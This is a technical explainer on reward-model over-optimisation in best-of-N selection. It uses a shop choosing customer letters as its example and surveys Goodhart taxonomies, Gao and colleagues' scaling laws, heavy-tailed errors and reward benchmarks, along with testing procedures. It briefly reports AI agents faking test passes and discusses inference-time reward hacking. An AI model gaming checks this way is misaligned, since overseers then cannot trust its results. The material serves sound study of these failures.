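The top-scoring of 16 letters has an average score of 2.50 but an average quality of only 1.25, so a shop that took the score literally would be disappointed. The gap widens as the shop compares more letters, but the winner's average quality also rises, so comparing more still helps. An individual winner can be poor, since a letter that scores exactly 2.50 has about a 4% chance of being worse than the average letter.

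Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for independent normal quality and error. When both average zero, it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of a high score would be quality. The best of 16 letters would then score 3.95 and have an average quality of 0.79. More noise makes selection less useful, but it never makes the best of 64 worse than the best of 16.

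### A scorer with a blind spot

Now suppose that quality runs evenly from 0 to 1 and that the scorer measures it exactly for 99% of letters. The other 1% have a quality of 0, but they contain something that fools the scorer into ranking them above every other letter. The shop gets a useful letter only if none of its N letters is of this kind, which has probability 0.99^N. In that case the winner's expected quality is N/(N+1), so overall

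expected quality = 0.99^N × N/(N+1)

| Letters compared | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

(The table counts top marks as a score of 1.) Quality peaks equally at nine and ten letters. With 64 letters, the shop does hardly better than by sending the first one it wrote, and with 256 it almost always sends a worthless one. The scores only go up, so the shop couldn't tell from them that quality had fallen.

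If the blind spot covers a share *p* of letters, average quality peaks when the shop compares about 1/√p letters. If it covers one letter in 10,000, average quality peaks at 0.98, with about 100 letters. Making the blind spot a hundred times smaller lets the shop compare only ten times as many letters before quality starts to fall.

An ordinary accuracy test would favour the scorer with the blind spot. Given two random letters, it ranks the better one higher 98% of the time, because it goes wrong only when one of the two is among the 1%. The noisy scorer does so 75% of the time. The scorer with the blind spot is an excellent choice when there are ten letters, but with 256 the shop would be much better off with the noisy one.

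### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The noisy scorer is an example of regressional failure. Selecting for a high score also selects for a high error, so the winner is worse than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic kind and say that no inexact measure can avoid it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of the list, argues that it isn't really a Goodhart failure. This objection has some merit. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between measure and goal, but the quality of the noisy scorer's winner is half its score whether the shop compares 4 letters or 256.

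*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right correction. For the noisy scorer, this means halving every score, which makes the shop's expectations realistic but doesn't change the ranking. The correction can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one letter scores 2.0 with the usual error, and another scores 1.6 after repeated judgements cut the error variance to 0.25. Their expected qualities are 1.0 and 1.28, so the shop should send the second letter despite its lower score.

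Extremal failure happens when selection reaches candidates for which the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. The blind spot is an example, because the scorer is useless in the top 1% of scores but reliable below that. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of change to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Extremal failure can also come from a rule that is too simple. If the shop fitted a straight line to data on letters of 100 to 300 words and found that shorter ones were better, its scorer would give the highest score to a one-word letter. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because the change can be sharp and come with little or no warning.

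In causal failure, someone changes the measure directly and so breaks its link with the goal. Suppose letters that quote the order number tend to be better because their writers had looked up the order. Choosing letters with an order number would then help the shop. But code that pasted the number into every letter would raise the scores without making the letters better informed. Best-of-N only chooses among finished letters, so it doesn't cause this kind of failure by itself.

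Adversarial failure requires someone else with different goals. Suppose the shop buys its letters from a supplier who wants to advertise an extended warranty and knows which phrases the shop's scorer overrates. Of the letters that advertise the warranty, the supplier submits only those that contain these phrases. Among the letters the shop sees, advertising the warranty is then linked to a high score, even if the two are unrelated across all possible letters. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the measure itself creates the motive, as in the story that colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the money. A language model that writes drafts without knowing how the shop will score them is not an adversary, but an agent that knows about a check may come closer to being one, like the agents that Rahman and colleagues found faking a pass.

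### Measuring the amount of selection

To study over-optimisation, researchers need a measure of how hard a system is selecting. They often use KL divergence, the measure of how far the chosen outputs differ from the generator's usual ones. For best-of-N it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

in nats. The formula follows from ranks. A candidate that scores higher than a fraction *u* of the others is N·u^(N−1) times as common among winners as among ordinary outputs. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio among winners, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log *u*, and the average of log *u* is −1/N.

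OpenAI compares best-of-N with a system that keeps drawing letters until one falls in a chosen set. That system's divergence is the negative logarithm of the chance that a single letter falls in the set, so it is log N when the set is the top 1/N of letters. Best-of-N is a little less strict because its winner sometimes ranks below the top 1/N, and for large N its divergence is almost one nat lower. The best-of-N divergence is 1.8 nats for 16 letters, 3.2 for 64 and 4.5 for 256.

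The formula assumes that no two candidates tie, but otherwise it doesn't depend on the scorer. Picking the top-scoring letter out of 64 gives a divergence of 3.2 nats with both the noisy scorer and the one that has a blind spot, even though it improves quality with one and reduces it with the other. Divergence measures only the amount of selection, so finding its effect on quality requires an experiment or a model of the scorer's errors.

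### Gao and colleagues' experiment

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how answer quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of the results to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model from the GPT-3 family then generated many answers to each prompt. The team selected the answer with the highest proxy score, and its gold score served as the measure of its true quality. As the number of answers per prompt grew, the selected answer's gold score rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising.

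For best-of-N, the gold score closely followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the improvement over an unselected answer. The constant α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β controls how strongly the curve bends down. The peak is at d = α/(2β).

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the improvement peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates. The improvement is 0.75 with either six candidates or about 22,000, so comparing 22,000 takes thousands of times as much computation as comparing six and gives the same quality.

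Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the curve using data with N up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats. The curve then predicted the results well for N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more selection before quality fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

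In the same study, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N for both the improvement and the decline. The same divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of over-optimisation, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues note that independent normal noise can't explain these results, because under their formula quality would always rise with the score. They attribute most of the decline to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy would keep rewarding length even in answers that were already too long.

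The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its models belong to the GPT-3 generation, and the gold model stood in for people, so the results don't measure any mismatch between the gold score and what people want. The curve also can't hold for every N, because it eventually falls without limit, while best-of-N can't choose anything worse than the generator's worst answer.

### Quality at each rank

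Gui and colleagues give a more general account that doesn't assume any particular curve. Let Q(u) be the average quality of candidates that score higher than a fraction *u* of the others. The expected quality of best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N·u^(N−1) du

This formula is a weighted average of quality over all ranks. Every rank has the same weight when N = 1, and the weight shifts towards the top ranks as N grows. The formula was already known, and Gui and colleagues contributed the results they derive from it.

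For the scorer with a blind spot, Q rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the lowest 99% of ranks, then drops to 0. Putting this into the formula gives 0.99^N × N/(N+1), as before. For the noisy scorer, Q rises all the way to the top rank, so the winner's expected quality keeps rising as N grows.

The effect of one more candidate is

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N × (1 − u) dQ(u)

where dQ(u) is the change in quality at rank *u*. A new candidate matters only if it beats the current winner. The winner so far ranks below *u* with probability u^N, and the newcomer ranks above *u* with probability 1 − u, so their product is the chance that the newcomer moves the choice past that rank. With the blind spot, the tenth letter adds an average of 0.0091 by improving on the best honest letter and loses 0.0091 by sometimes being a worthless letter that wins. This is why nine and ten letters are equally good.

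Gui and colleagues prove that the graph of V against N never has more turning points than the graph of Q against rank. If quality never falls as the score rank rises, comparing more candidates never hurts on average. If quality rises with rank up to some point and then falls, V also has a single peak, and it is best to stop at the first N where one more candidate no longer helps. If quality falls with rank from the start, N = 1 is best. A dip in quality among middling ranks may have no visible effect on V, because the averaging can smooth it out.

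Average quality can have more than one peak as the number of candidates grows, even if quality on each task has only one. Suppose quality peaks at three candidates on easy letters and at 100 on hard ones. The average over both groups could rise, fall, rise and fall again, so stopping at the first fall would be too early for the hard letters.

### How the size of errors affects the top ranks

Whether Q turns down depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Suppose half the letters are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. Each letter's score is its quality plus an error. The table shows the chance that a letter with a given score is good for four patterns of error:

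| Errors | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 10 | With ever more letters, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom) | 75% | 71% | 60% | Returns to the average |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for good letters and 2 for bad | 67% | 14% | Almost 0% | Approaches the worst possible |

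A letter that scores 10 is either good with an error of 9 or bad with an error of 10. With normal errors, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than one of 9, so the letter is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, each increase of 1 in the size of an error makes it 2.7 times rarer, so all scores above 1 are equally strong evidence that the letter is good.

As heavy-tailed errors get larger, they become rarer more slowly than at any constant rate. In the table's example, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than one of 9, and at higher scores the ratio approaches 1. The score then gives almost no information about the letter, so choosing the top score becomes like choosing at random. Some selection still helps. Gui and colleagues calculated the best N for letters like these, half of them good, and found 5 for *t* errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and between 22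 and 24 with five. (More degrees of freedom mean lighter tails.) Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed the best N.

The last row of the table has the worst outcome, even though all its errors are normally distributed. A bad letter needs an error of 10, or five standard deviations, to get the same score as a good letter with an error of nine standard deviations. Nearly all the highest scores therefore belong to bad letters, even though good letters score higher on average. Gui and colleagues show that when errors are normal but unequal in size, best-of-N ends up at the quality level with the largest errors. This is harmless if the scorer's errors are largest for excellent letters, but disastrous if they are largest for terrible ones. In one of their simulations of this kind, more selection lowered quality even though the scorer ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly.

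*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) draws a similar distinction. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. By their definitions, the heavy-tailed errors in the table lead to the weak form, since the shop ends up with an average letter, and the unequal normal errors lead to the strong form.

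### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already proved a closely related result about heavy tails. They accept any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold, instead of taking the best of N. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail, the expected quality of an accepted candidate returns to the generator's average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the outcome is no worse than not selecting at all.

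Comparing the tail of the errors with the tail of quality matters when quality has no upper limit. A trading program can occasionally make an enormous profit, so an enormous score may be accurate. Kwa and colleagues assume that quality has no upper limit and that the probability of large errors falls faster than exponentially, as it does for normal errors. Expected quality then grows without limit as the score threshold rises. Laplace errors don't meet the condition on errors, which is consistent with the plateau that Gui and colleagues found.

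Kwa and colleagues mainly studied training, where developers often penalise KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour. When errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may offer no protection. Suppose one answer in a million scores 1,000 points above the average because of an error. A model that learned to give such an answer once in 1,000 times would raise its average score by about one point without improving in quality. The divergence would be about 0.006 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for choosing the higher-scoring of two answers.

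To test whether real errors are heavy-tailed, the team used two open-weight reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a language model. The score distributions mostly looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to exploit. Using the best text it found for 1% of outputs would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

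Light tails make Gao and colleagues' results puzzling, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause quality to fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent. Features that inflate the proxy score, such as excessive length, may also make an answer worse. Kwa and colleagues also mention other possible explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open-weight ones.

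### Errors that depend on quality

Most of the reassuring results assume that the scorer's errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose the scorer in the blind spot example instead gives top marks to a random 1% of letters, whose average quality is 0.5, the same as for all letters. The average quality of the top-scoring letter then peaks at 0.88 with 14 letters and falls to 0.75 with 64 and 0.54 with 256. When the 1% were all worthless, it fell much further, to 0.52 with 64 letters and 0.08 with 256.

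Real scorers often make errors that depend on a candidate's quality. A website repair can pass the check because it fakes the test order. A letter with an unfounded promise of Friday delivery may score higher than one that says the date is uncertain. In the driving benchmark, trajectories on the wrong side of the road kept their full score because the formula ignored direction.

Errors can also depend on quality without favouring bad candidates on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer measures very good and very bad candidates exactly but makes normally distributed errors, averaging zero, on those within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores come almost entirely from these middling candidates when they have large positive errors, so the quality of the selected candidates stays within one standard deviation of the average, however high the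 score threshold. A test that only checked whether the scorer was right on average at each level of quality would not detect this problem.

### Other assumptions

Limiting the range of scores doesn't remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart in training, because no single answer can raise the average much. But rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 keeps their order, so best-of-N still picks the same candidate. The scorer with a blind spot never gave a score above 1, yet with 256 candidates it still chose a worthless letter more than nine times out of ten.

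The formulas also assume that a fixed generator produces each candidate independently. A search that builds new candidates from earlier winners, as some driving planners do, can reach plans that the generator would almost never produce. Selection is then stronger than the number of candidates implies, and a flaw that is extremely rare in the generator's own output may appear quickly.

When a judge only passes or fails a software agent's attempts, the passing attempts tie for the top score, so extra attempts soon stop helping.

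When quality is simply good or bad, Gui and colleagues have a result that doesn't require independent errors or any particular distribution:

odds that a candidate with score *s* is good = overall odds × (frequency of *s* among good candidates / frequency of *s* among bad candidates)

If a third of the shop's letters are good, the odds that a random letter is good are 1 to 2. If good letters reach a score of 9 four times as often as bad ones do, the odds at that score are 2 to 1. If bad letters reach it four times as often as good ones do, the odds are 1 to 8, and choosing a letter with a 9 is worse than choosing at random. Best-of-N depends on the ratio between these rates at the scores that usually win, not at ordinary scores.

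Those scores may lie outside the range the shop has tested. If a flaw affects only the top fraction δ of candidates, it can change the expected quality of best-of-N by at most Nδ times the full range of quality. A flaw in the top 1 in 10,000 could lower expected quality by at most 0.64% of the range with 64 letters, but by up to 63% with 10,000. Gui and colleagues conclude that no test with a limited number of candidates can prove that quality will never fall with more. In the real candidate pools they tested, however, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

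## Testing a scoring function and choosing how many candidates to compare

The best number of candidates depends on the tasks, the generator and the scoring function, so the shop has to measure it on its own letters. It needs a pool of letters that have been scored and independently checked for quality. It can use this one pool to work out how best-of-N would perform for every N up to the pool's size.

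### Testing with a pool of candidates

1. Take a few hundred typical customer messages and have the usual generator write the same number of letters for each, say 32.
2. Score every letter, giving the scoring function exactly the input it will get in the live system.
3. Have a stronger, independent check assess the letters without seeing their scores. If there are too many letters, check all 32 for a random sample of the messages.
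4. Sort the letters for each message by score, average the checked quality at each rank across messages, and plot it. Letters with tied scores all get the average quality of their group.
5. Compute the best-of-N curve from these averages.
6. Choose N on half of the messages and confirm the gain on the other half.

For step 5, Gui and colleagues use an exact formula. If there are K letters per message and q_j is the average quality at rank j, with the top score at rank K, then

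V(N) = Σ q_j × C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), summed from j = N to K

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that the letter at rank j wins when the shop draws N of the K letters at random. For that to happen, the draw must include this letter, and the other N − 1 must all come from the j − 1 letters below it.

Suppose the shop has eight letters per message, and their average quality from the lowest rank to the highest is 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.45. Quality rises with score until the top rank, where it drops. The formula gives:

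| Letters compared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of the winner | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Three letters give the best result, and six do slightly worse than one. Two letters do almost as well as three and cost a third less, so the shop might reasonably choose two.

Step 6 is necessary because the highest point on a measured curve is partly luck, for the same reason that a top-scoring letter tends to be worse than its score suggests. The shop should split the messages rather than the letters, since letters about the same message are equally hard to get right. It also needs enough messages. In one test by Gui and colleagues with about 500 tasks, the estimated gain from a lower N was 5.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.4 to 9.3. With 50 tasks, the interval would be about three times as wide, so the shop could detect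 only a severe failure.

The shop shouldn't use an N larger than its pool, even if the curve is still rising at the end. A pool of 32 letters per message may contain too few examples of a rare flaw to show what would happen with 200.

The check in step 3 has to be independent because a check with the same faults as the scorer will miss the scorer's mistakes. If language models do the check, using two can make it more reliable. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) kept a factual-accuracy example only if two models from different companies agreed, which removed about 30% of those examples. But discarding disputed cases can make a scorer look better than it is, as Bakshi and Bose found when people marked most pairs of robot plans as ties. The shop could have a person decide the disputed letters instead.

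### Why ranking accuracy can miss the problem

Developers usually test a scoring function by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better candidate gets the higher score. When 64 candidates are compared, the highest-scoring one comes from the top 1% of all scores nearly half the time. Only about 2% of random pairs include a candidate from that group, so a scorer could rank all of those pairs wrongly and lose only about two percentage points of accuracy.

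Averaging ranking accuracy over many kinds of task can also hide a failure on one of them. When Malik and colleagues published their benchmark, the reward model with the highest overall score, 84.1, scored 98.4 for recognising answers that stayed on topic but only 66.3 for recognising answers that followed precise instructions. The score for precise instructions should matter more to a shop with strict rules about what its letters say.

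### How well public benchmarks predict results

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. In most areas, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and hadn't appeared in other tests. One area, called Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good scorer should rank every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

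Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicted how well a reward model would select answers. They had 113 reward models choose from the same sets of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

That correlation is strong, but the 113 reward models ranged from very weak to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The benchmark is less useful for choosing between two decent scorers. For example, a reward model that scored 66.7 on the benchmark averaged 50.0 with best-of-16, while one that scored 60.0 averaged 53.6. The team also chose a fairly weak generator, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of scorer made little difference.

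The benchmark predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same generator by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted bad results, but reward models that scored from about 50 to 69 worked almost equally well if they came from the same family as the generator and had learned from similar prompts. The reward model that gave the best results of the 17 when selecting answers came from a different family, and training with it raised the generator's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model built on the generator itself scored 17 points lower on the benchmark, but training with it raised the average to 60.7.

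*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). One part contains 16,038 choices people made between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all of which a program can mark right or wrong. The second part is already the kind of pool the shop needs, and Frick and colleagues used it to draw best-of-N curves. On one set of coding problems, many reward models chose worse answers as N grew.

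Frick and colleagues then trained a small Llama model with each of nine reward models. Each reward model scored 16 answers per prompt, and the Llama model learned to prefer the top-scoring answer to a lower-ranked one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting models. The votes correlated most strongly, at 0.77, with how often a reward model had agreed with people's individual choices. Judging each reward model mainly by its weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a model in training can exploit any weakness. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall barely predicted the votes.

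With only nine reward models, the true correlation behind the observed 0.77 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many predictors, so the best one probably looks better than it is. Testing still matters, because training with four of the nine left the Llama model rated slightly lower in the votes than before, though within the margin of error. Among these reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, were correlated with worse results.

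*RM-Bench* (2024), which tests reward models on subtle errors and differences in style, also reports that models with higher benchmark scores gave larger best-of-N gains in code and maths. A public benchmark is therefore a sensible way to shortlist scorers, but the shop would still have to test the shortlist on its own letters to choose one and set N.

### Where more candidates made the results worse

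Gui and colleagues used PPE's checked answers to find out how often best-of-N fails with real reward models. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task (maths, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions), which gave 65 combinations. For each combination they calculated a tail statistic:

tail excess = average quality of the four top-scoring answers − average quality of all 32

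If 70% of the four highest-scoring answers are correct and 55% of all 32 are, the tail excess is +15 percentage points. A negative value means the highest-scoring answers are correct less often than answers picked at random.

Six of the 65 combinations had a negative tail excess, and all six were in coding:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Points lost by N = 32 |
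|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus clearly showed quality rising with N and then falling. With the last four, quality was highest with a single answer, so any selection lowered it. The losses for Skywork and the smaller InternLM2 model could be due to chance.

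Failures were therefore rare overall, but they affected nearly half of the reward models on coding tasks. All 13 reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The size of the losses also depends on how Frick and colleagues built the pools. They removed most prompts that a generator almost always got right or almost always got wrong. The choice of answer matters little on such prompts, so both gains and losses would be smaller in ordinary use, which includes them.

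The wrong programs that ranked at the top looked well made. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and were more likely to run without a syntax error, define the requested function and include a description of it, but less likely to include examples or tests. These are only associations, so they don't prove that a polished appearance raised the reward models' scores.

The same reward model can also be safe with one generator and harmful with another. On the coding tasks, Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points for answers by Llama 3 8B and −12.7 points for answers by Claude 3 Haiku. A team that changes its generator should repeat the test even if it keeps its scorer.

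#### Predicting when a lower N helps

Gui and colleagues also tested the full procedure. They split the prompts for each combination in half and calculated the tail excess on one half. If the excess was negative, they used that half to choose the best limit on N. Otherwise, they kept N at 32. They then measured the effect on the other half and repeated the process with the halves swapped. For the six combinations in the table, the limit raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points, because most needed no limit.

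In nine of the 130 half-tests, the best limit from the first half clearly improved results on the second. To compare ways of predicting these nine, the team used AUC, which here is the chance that a measure gives a higher risk to a case where the limit helped than to one where it didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. The tail statistic had an AUC of 0.983 and ranking accuracy had 0.972, and the difference could easily be chance. **The tail statistic did about as well as ranking accuracy.**

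In the table, the reward models that failed on coding ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test on coding tasks would have exposed them, though an accuracy score averaged over all five kinds of task might have missed them. Plotting quality against rank also shows which values of N are at risk. The tail statistic could detect a fault that is confined to the very top scores and barely affects accuracy, but none of these 65 combinations clearly has one.

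A third measure used only the spread of the highest scores and needed no labels. Its AUC was 0.355, which is worse than guessing.

### A maths scorer that didn't see the question

Gui and colleagues also ran a controlled test with larger pools. Qwen2.5-7B generated 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none showed a clear decline as N grew.

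The team then gave the reward models only the answers. With one model, Tulu 3 8B, the share of top-scored answers that were correct peaked at N = 4 and was about 6 points lower at N = 256 (interval 3.2 to 8.8). The generator and the answers were unchanged, so the difference came entirely from the reward model's input.

Another experiment suggests that the missing question may not explain the result with Tulu. The team put the answers back into the usual chat format, with the words "Question omitted" in place of the question. The peak moved to 96 answers, and the fall after it was only 0.8 points, which could be chance. In the version that failed, the answer had appeared as if the user had written it, which may have made the reward model's scores less reliable. A developer could easily make the same formatting mistake when connecting a scorer to a live system, so step 2 requires the live input.

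### Testing with deliberate edits

Before the shop has collected many labels, it can look for faults in a scorer by editing a good letter and scoring it again, as in the test that exposed the summed medical rubric. Deleting the delivery date or promising a refund that the rules forbid should lower the score, while paraphrasing the letter or adding a paragraph about couriers should leave it about the same.

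The size of a change in score matters only relative to the usual gap between the best and second-best letters. If a paragraph about couriers adds 0.5 points, padding will often determine which letter wins when that gap is 0.2 points, but rarely when it is 2 points.

The shop can also swap the customers' messages, so that the scorer rates each letter alongside someone else's complaint. When Gui and colleagues did this with the maths answers, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell from 74% to 61% for Tulu and from 81% to 64% for another reward model, Skywork Qwen3-4B. When they hid the question, Skywork still ranked 79% correctly. A maths answer usually includes its own working, so a scorer can often detect a mistake without the question. But a perfectly written letter about a cracked kettle can be useless to a customer whose toaster is late. If hiding or swapping the messages hardly changes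 the scores of the shop's letters, the scores don't measure whether a letter answers the customer.

Passing an edit test is weaker evidence than failing one. Malik and colleagues made some of their wrong answers by telling a language model to include subtle factual errors, and collected others that models had produced by accident. The accidental errors were harder for reward models to detect. So whenever the shop finds a real letter that is bad, it should add it to the test.

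### Signs to watch in use

The generator, the customers and the scorer may all change after the test. If the shop keeps the scores and lengths of all the candidates, not just the winners, it can watch for three signs of trouble.

The first is growing length. The shop should compare each winner's length with that of the other letters for the same message, because a complicated complaint may need a longer reply. If winners are longer than the others and the difference grows with N, someone should read the longest ones. Winners that get shorter relative to the others also deserve attention. In the maths test that failed, Tulu's highest-scoring answers were shorter than the others and less likely to contain a clearly marked final answer.

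Many ties at the top are another sign, because extra candidates then add work without improving the choice. But ties for first place may be much less common than ties in general. In a typical combination from Gui and colleagues' study, 73% of prompts had a tie somewhere among the 32 answers, but only 7% had one at the boundary of the top four. The shop should break ties at random, since always taking the first or longest letter adds an unintended preference for position or length.

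The most serious warning sign is a score that rises while results on independent checks stay flat. A higher score alone is weak evidence that the outputs are better, because the top score rises with the number of candidates even when the scores are pure noise. Research on Rubric Dropout uses the same gap between the optimised score and a separate one to detect over-optimisation in training.

To check for this each month, the shop could show staff the winning letter and another letter chosen at random from those written for the same message, without saying which is which. If staff prefer the winner only half the time, selection isn't helping. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so 55 wins could happen even if selection had no benefit, while 70 would be good evidence that it helps.

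### When no trustworthy check exists

No program or expert can settle whether an output has some qualities, such as whether a letter is considerate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that evaluation is especially hard without a precise definition of success, and describes studies that relied on participants' ratings and written comments. Comments can mention faults that the score doesn't cover. One person's opinion is a weak check, but combining many opinions makes it stronger. Frick and colleagues combined the choices of 6,120 people in the human part of PPE, partly to avoid depending on any one person's taste.

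The shop can also count how many customers have to write again. After removing any candidate letters that break its rules, it could send the top-scoring letter to half of its customers and a randomly chosen one to the other half, then compare the two groups. This is slow, because the shop would need about 900 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from, say, 20% to 15%. The measure also needs testing, because customers who give up in frustration don't write again either.

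A second scorer can help find doubtful cases, and a person should read the letter if the two scorers strongly disagree about a winner. But agreement doesn't prove that they are right, since both may score a confident promise above an honest "probably". Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers written by the model they were built on, so a second scorer from the same family as the first may share its biases.

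If none of these checks is practical, the shop should keep N small. The best of four letters scores higher than 80% of the generator's letters on average, and has only a 4% chance of being in the top 1% of scores. The shop therefore gets much of the benefit of a good scorer while rarely relying on scores so high that nobody has checked them.

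## Selection rules that rely less on the highest score

Capping N limits the damage from a faulty scoring function but also the gain from a good one. The shop could instead write many letters and change how it picks among them, so that one mistaken high score is less likely to determine its choice.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N, which Khattar and colleagues tried on a robot arm, picks the winner at random, with better odds for higher scores. The shop would pick letter *i* with probability

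exp(λ × scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ × scoreⱼ)

where λ is the sharpness. For three letters that score 2, 1 and 0, the chances are:

| Sharpness | Letter scoring 2 | Letter scoring 1 | Letter scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

The scorer with a blind spot gives a top mark of 1 to the 1% of letters that are worthless. With 256 letters, plain best-of-N has an average quality of 0.08. Soft selection with a sharpness of 11 raises this to about 0.82, because the hundreds of other letters together carry more weight than the few worthless ones. But plain best-of-N also reaches 0.82 with only ten letters, so soft selection here prevents the extra 246 letters from lowering quality but gains nothing from them.

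The rule also assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful. If the scorer gave the worthless letters a 2 instead of a 1, each would count about 60,000 times as much as before, and average quality would fall below 0.1 again.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ, which can be hard to choose together. Their alternative, Best-of-Poisson, has only one setting, μ. The shop draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, writes that many letters and sends the highest-scoring one. With μ = 3, it writes four letters on average, but only one letter 5% of the time and eight or more 3% of the time.

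Drawing a random number of candidates brings Best-of-Poisson close to the best possible trade-off between average score and KL divergence from the generator. For a given divergence, the highest average score comes from weighting every possible output by exp(λ × score). A language model can't do this exactly, because it would have to add up the weights of all possible texts. When ranks replace raw scores, Best-of-Poisson achieves the same average score with at most 0.007 nats of extra divergence. The same weighting is the optimum for training with a KL penalty, so a developer can use Best-of-Poisson to try different penalties without training a model for each.

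However, "ideal" here refers to the proxy score. In Khalaf and colleagues' tests, true quality rose and then fell as μ grew, just as it did for best-of-N. Someone still has to find the right setting, and they propose a method called HedgeTune for this:

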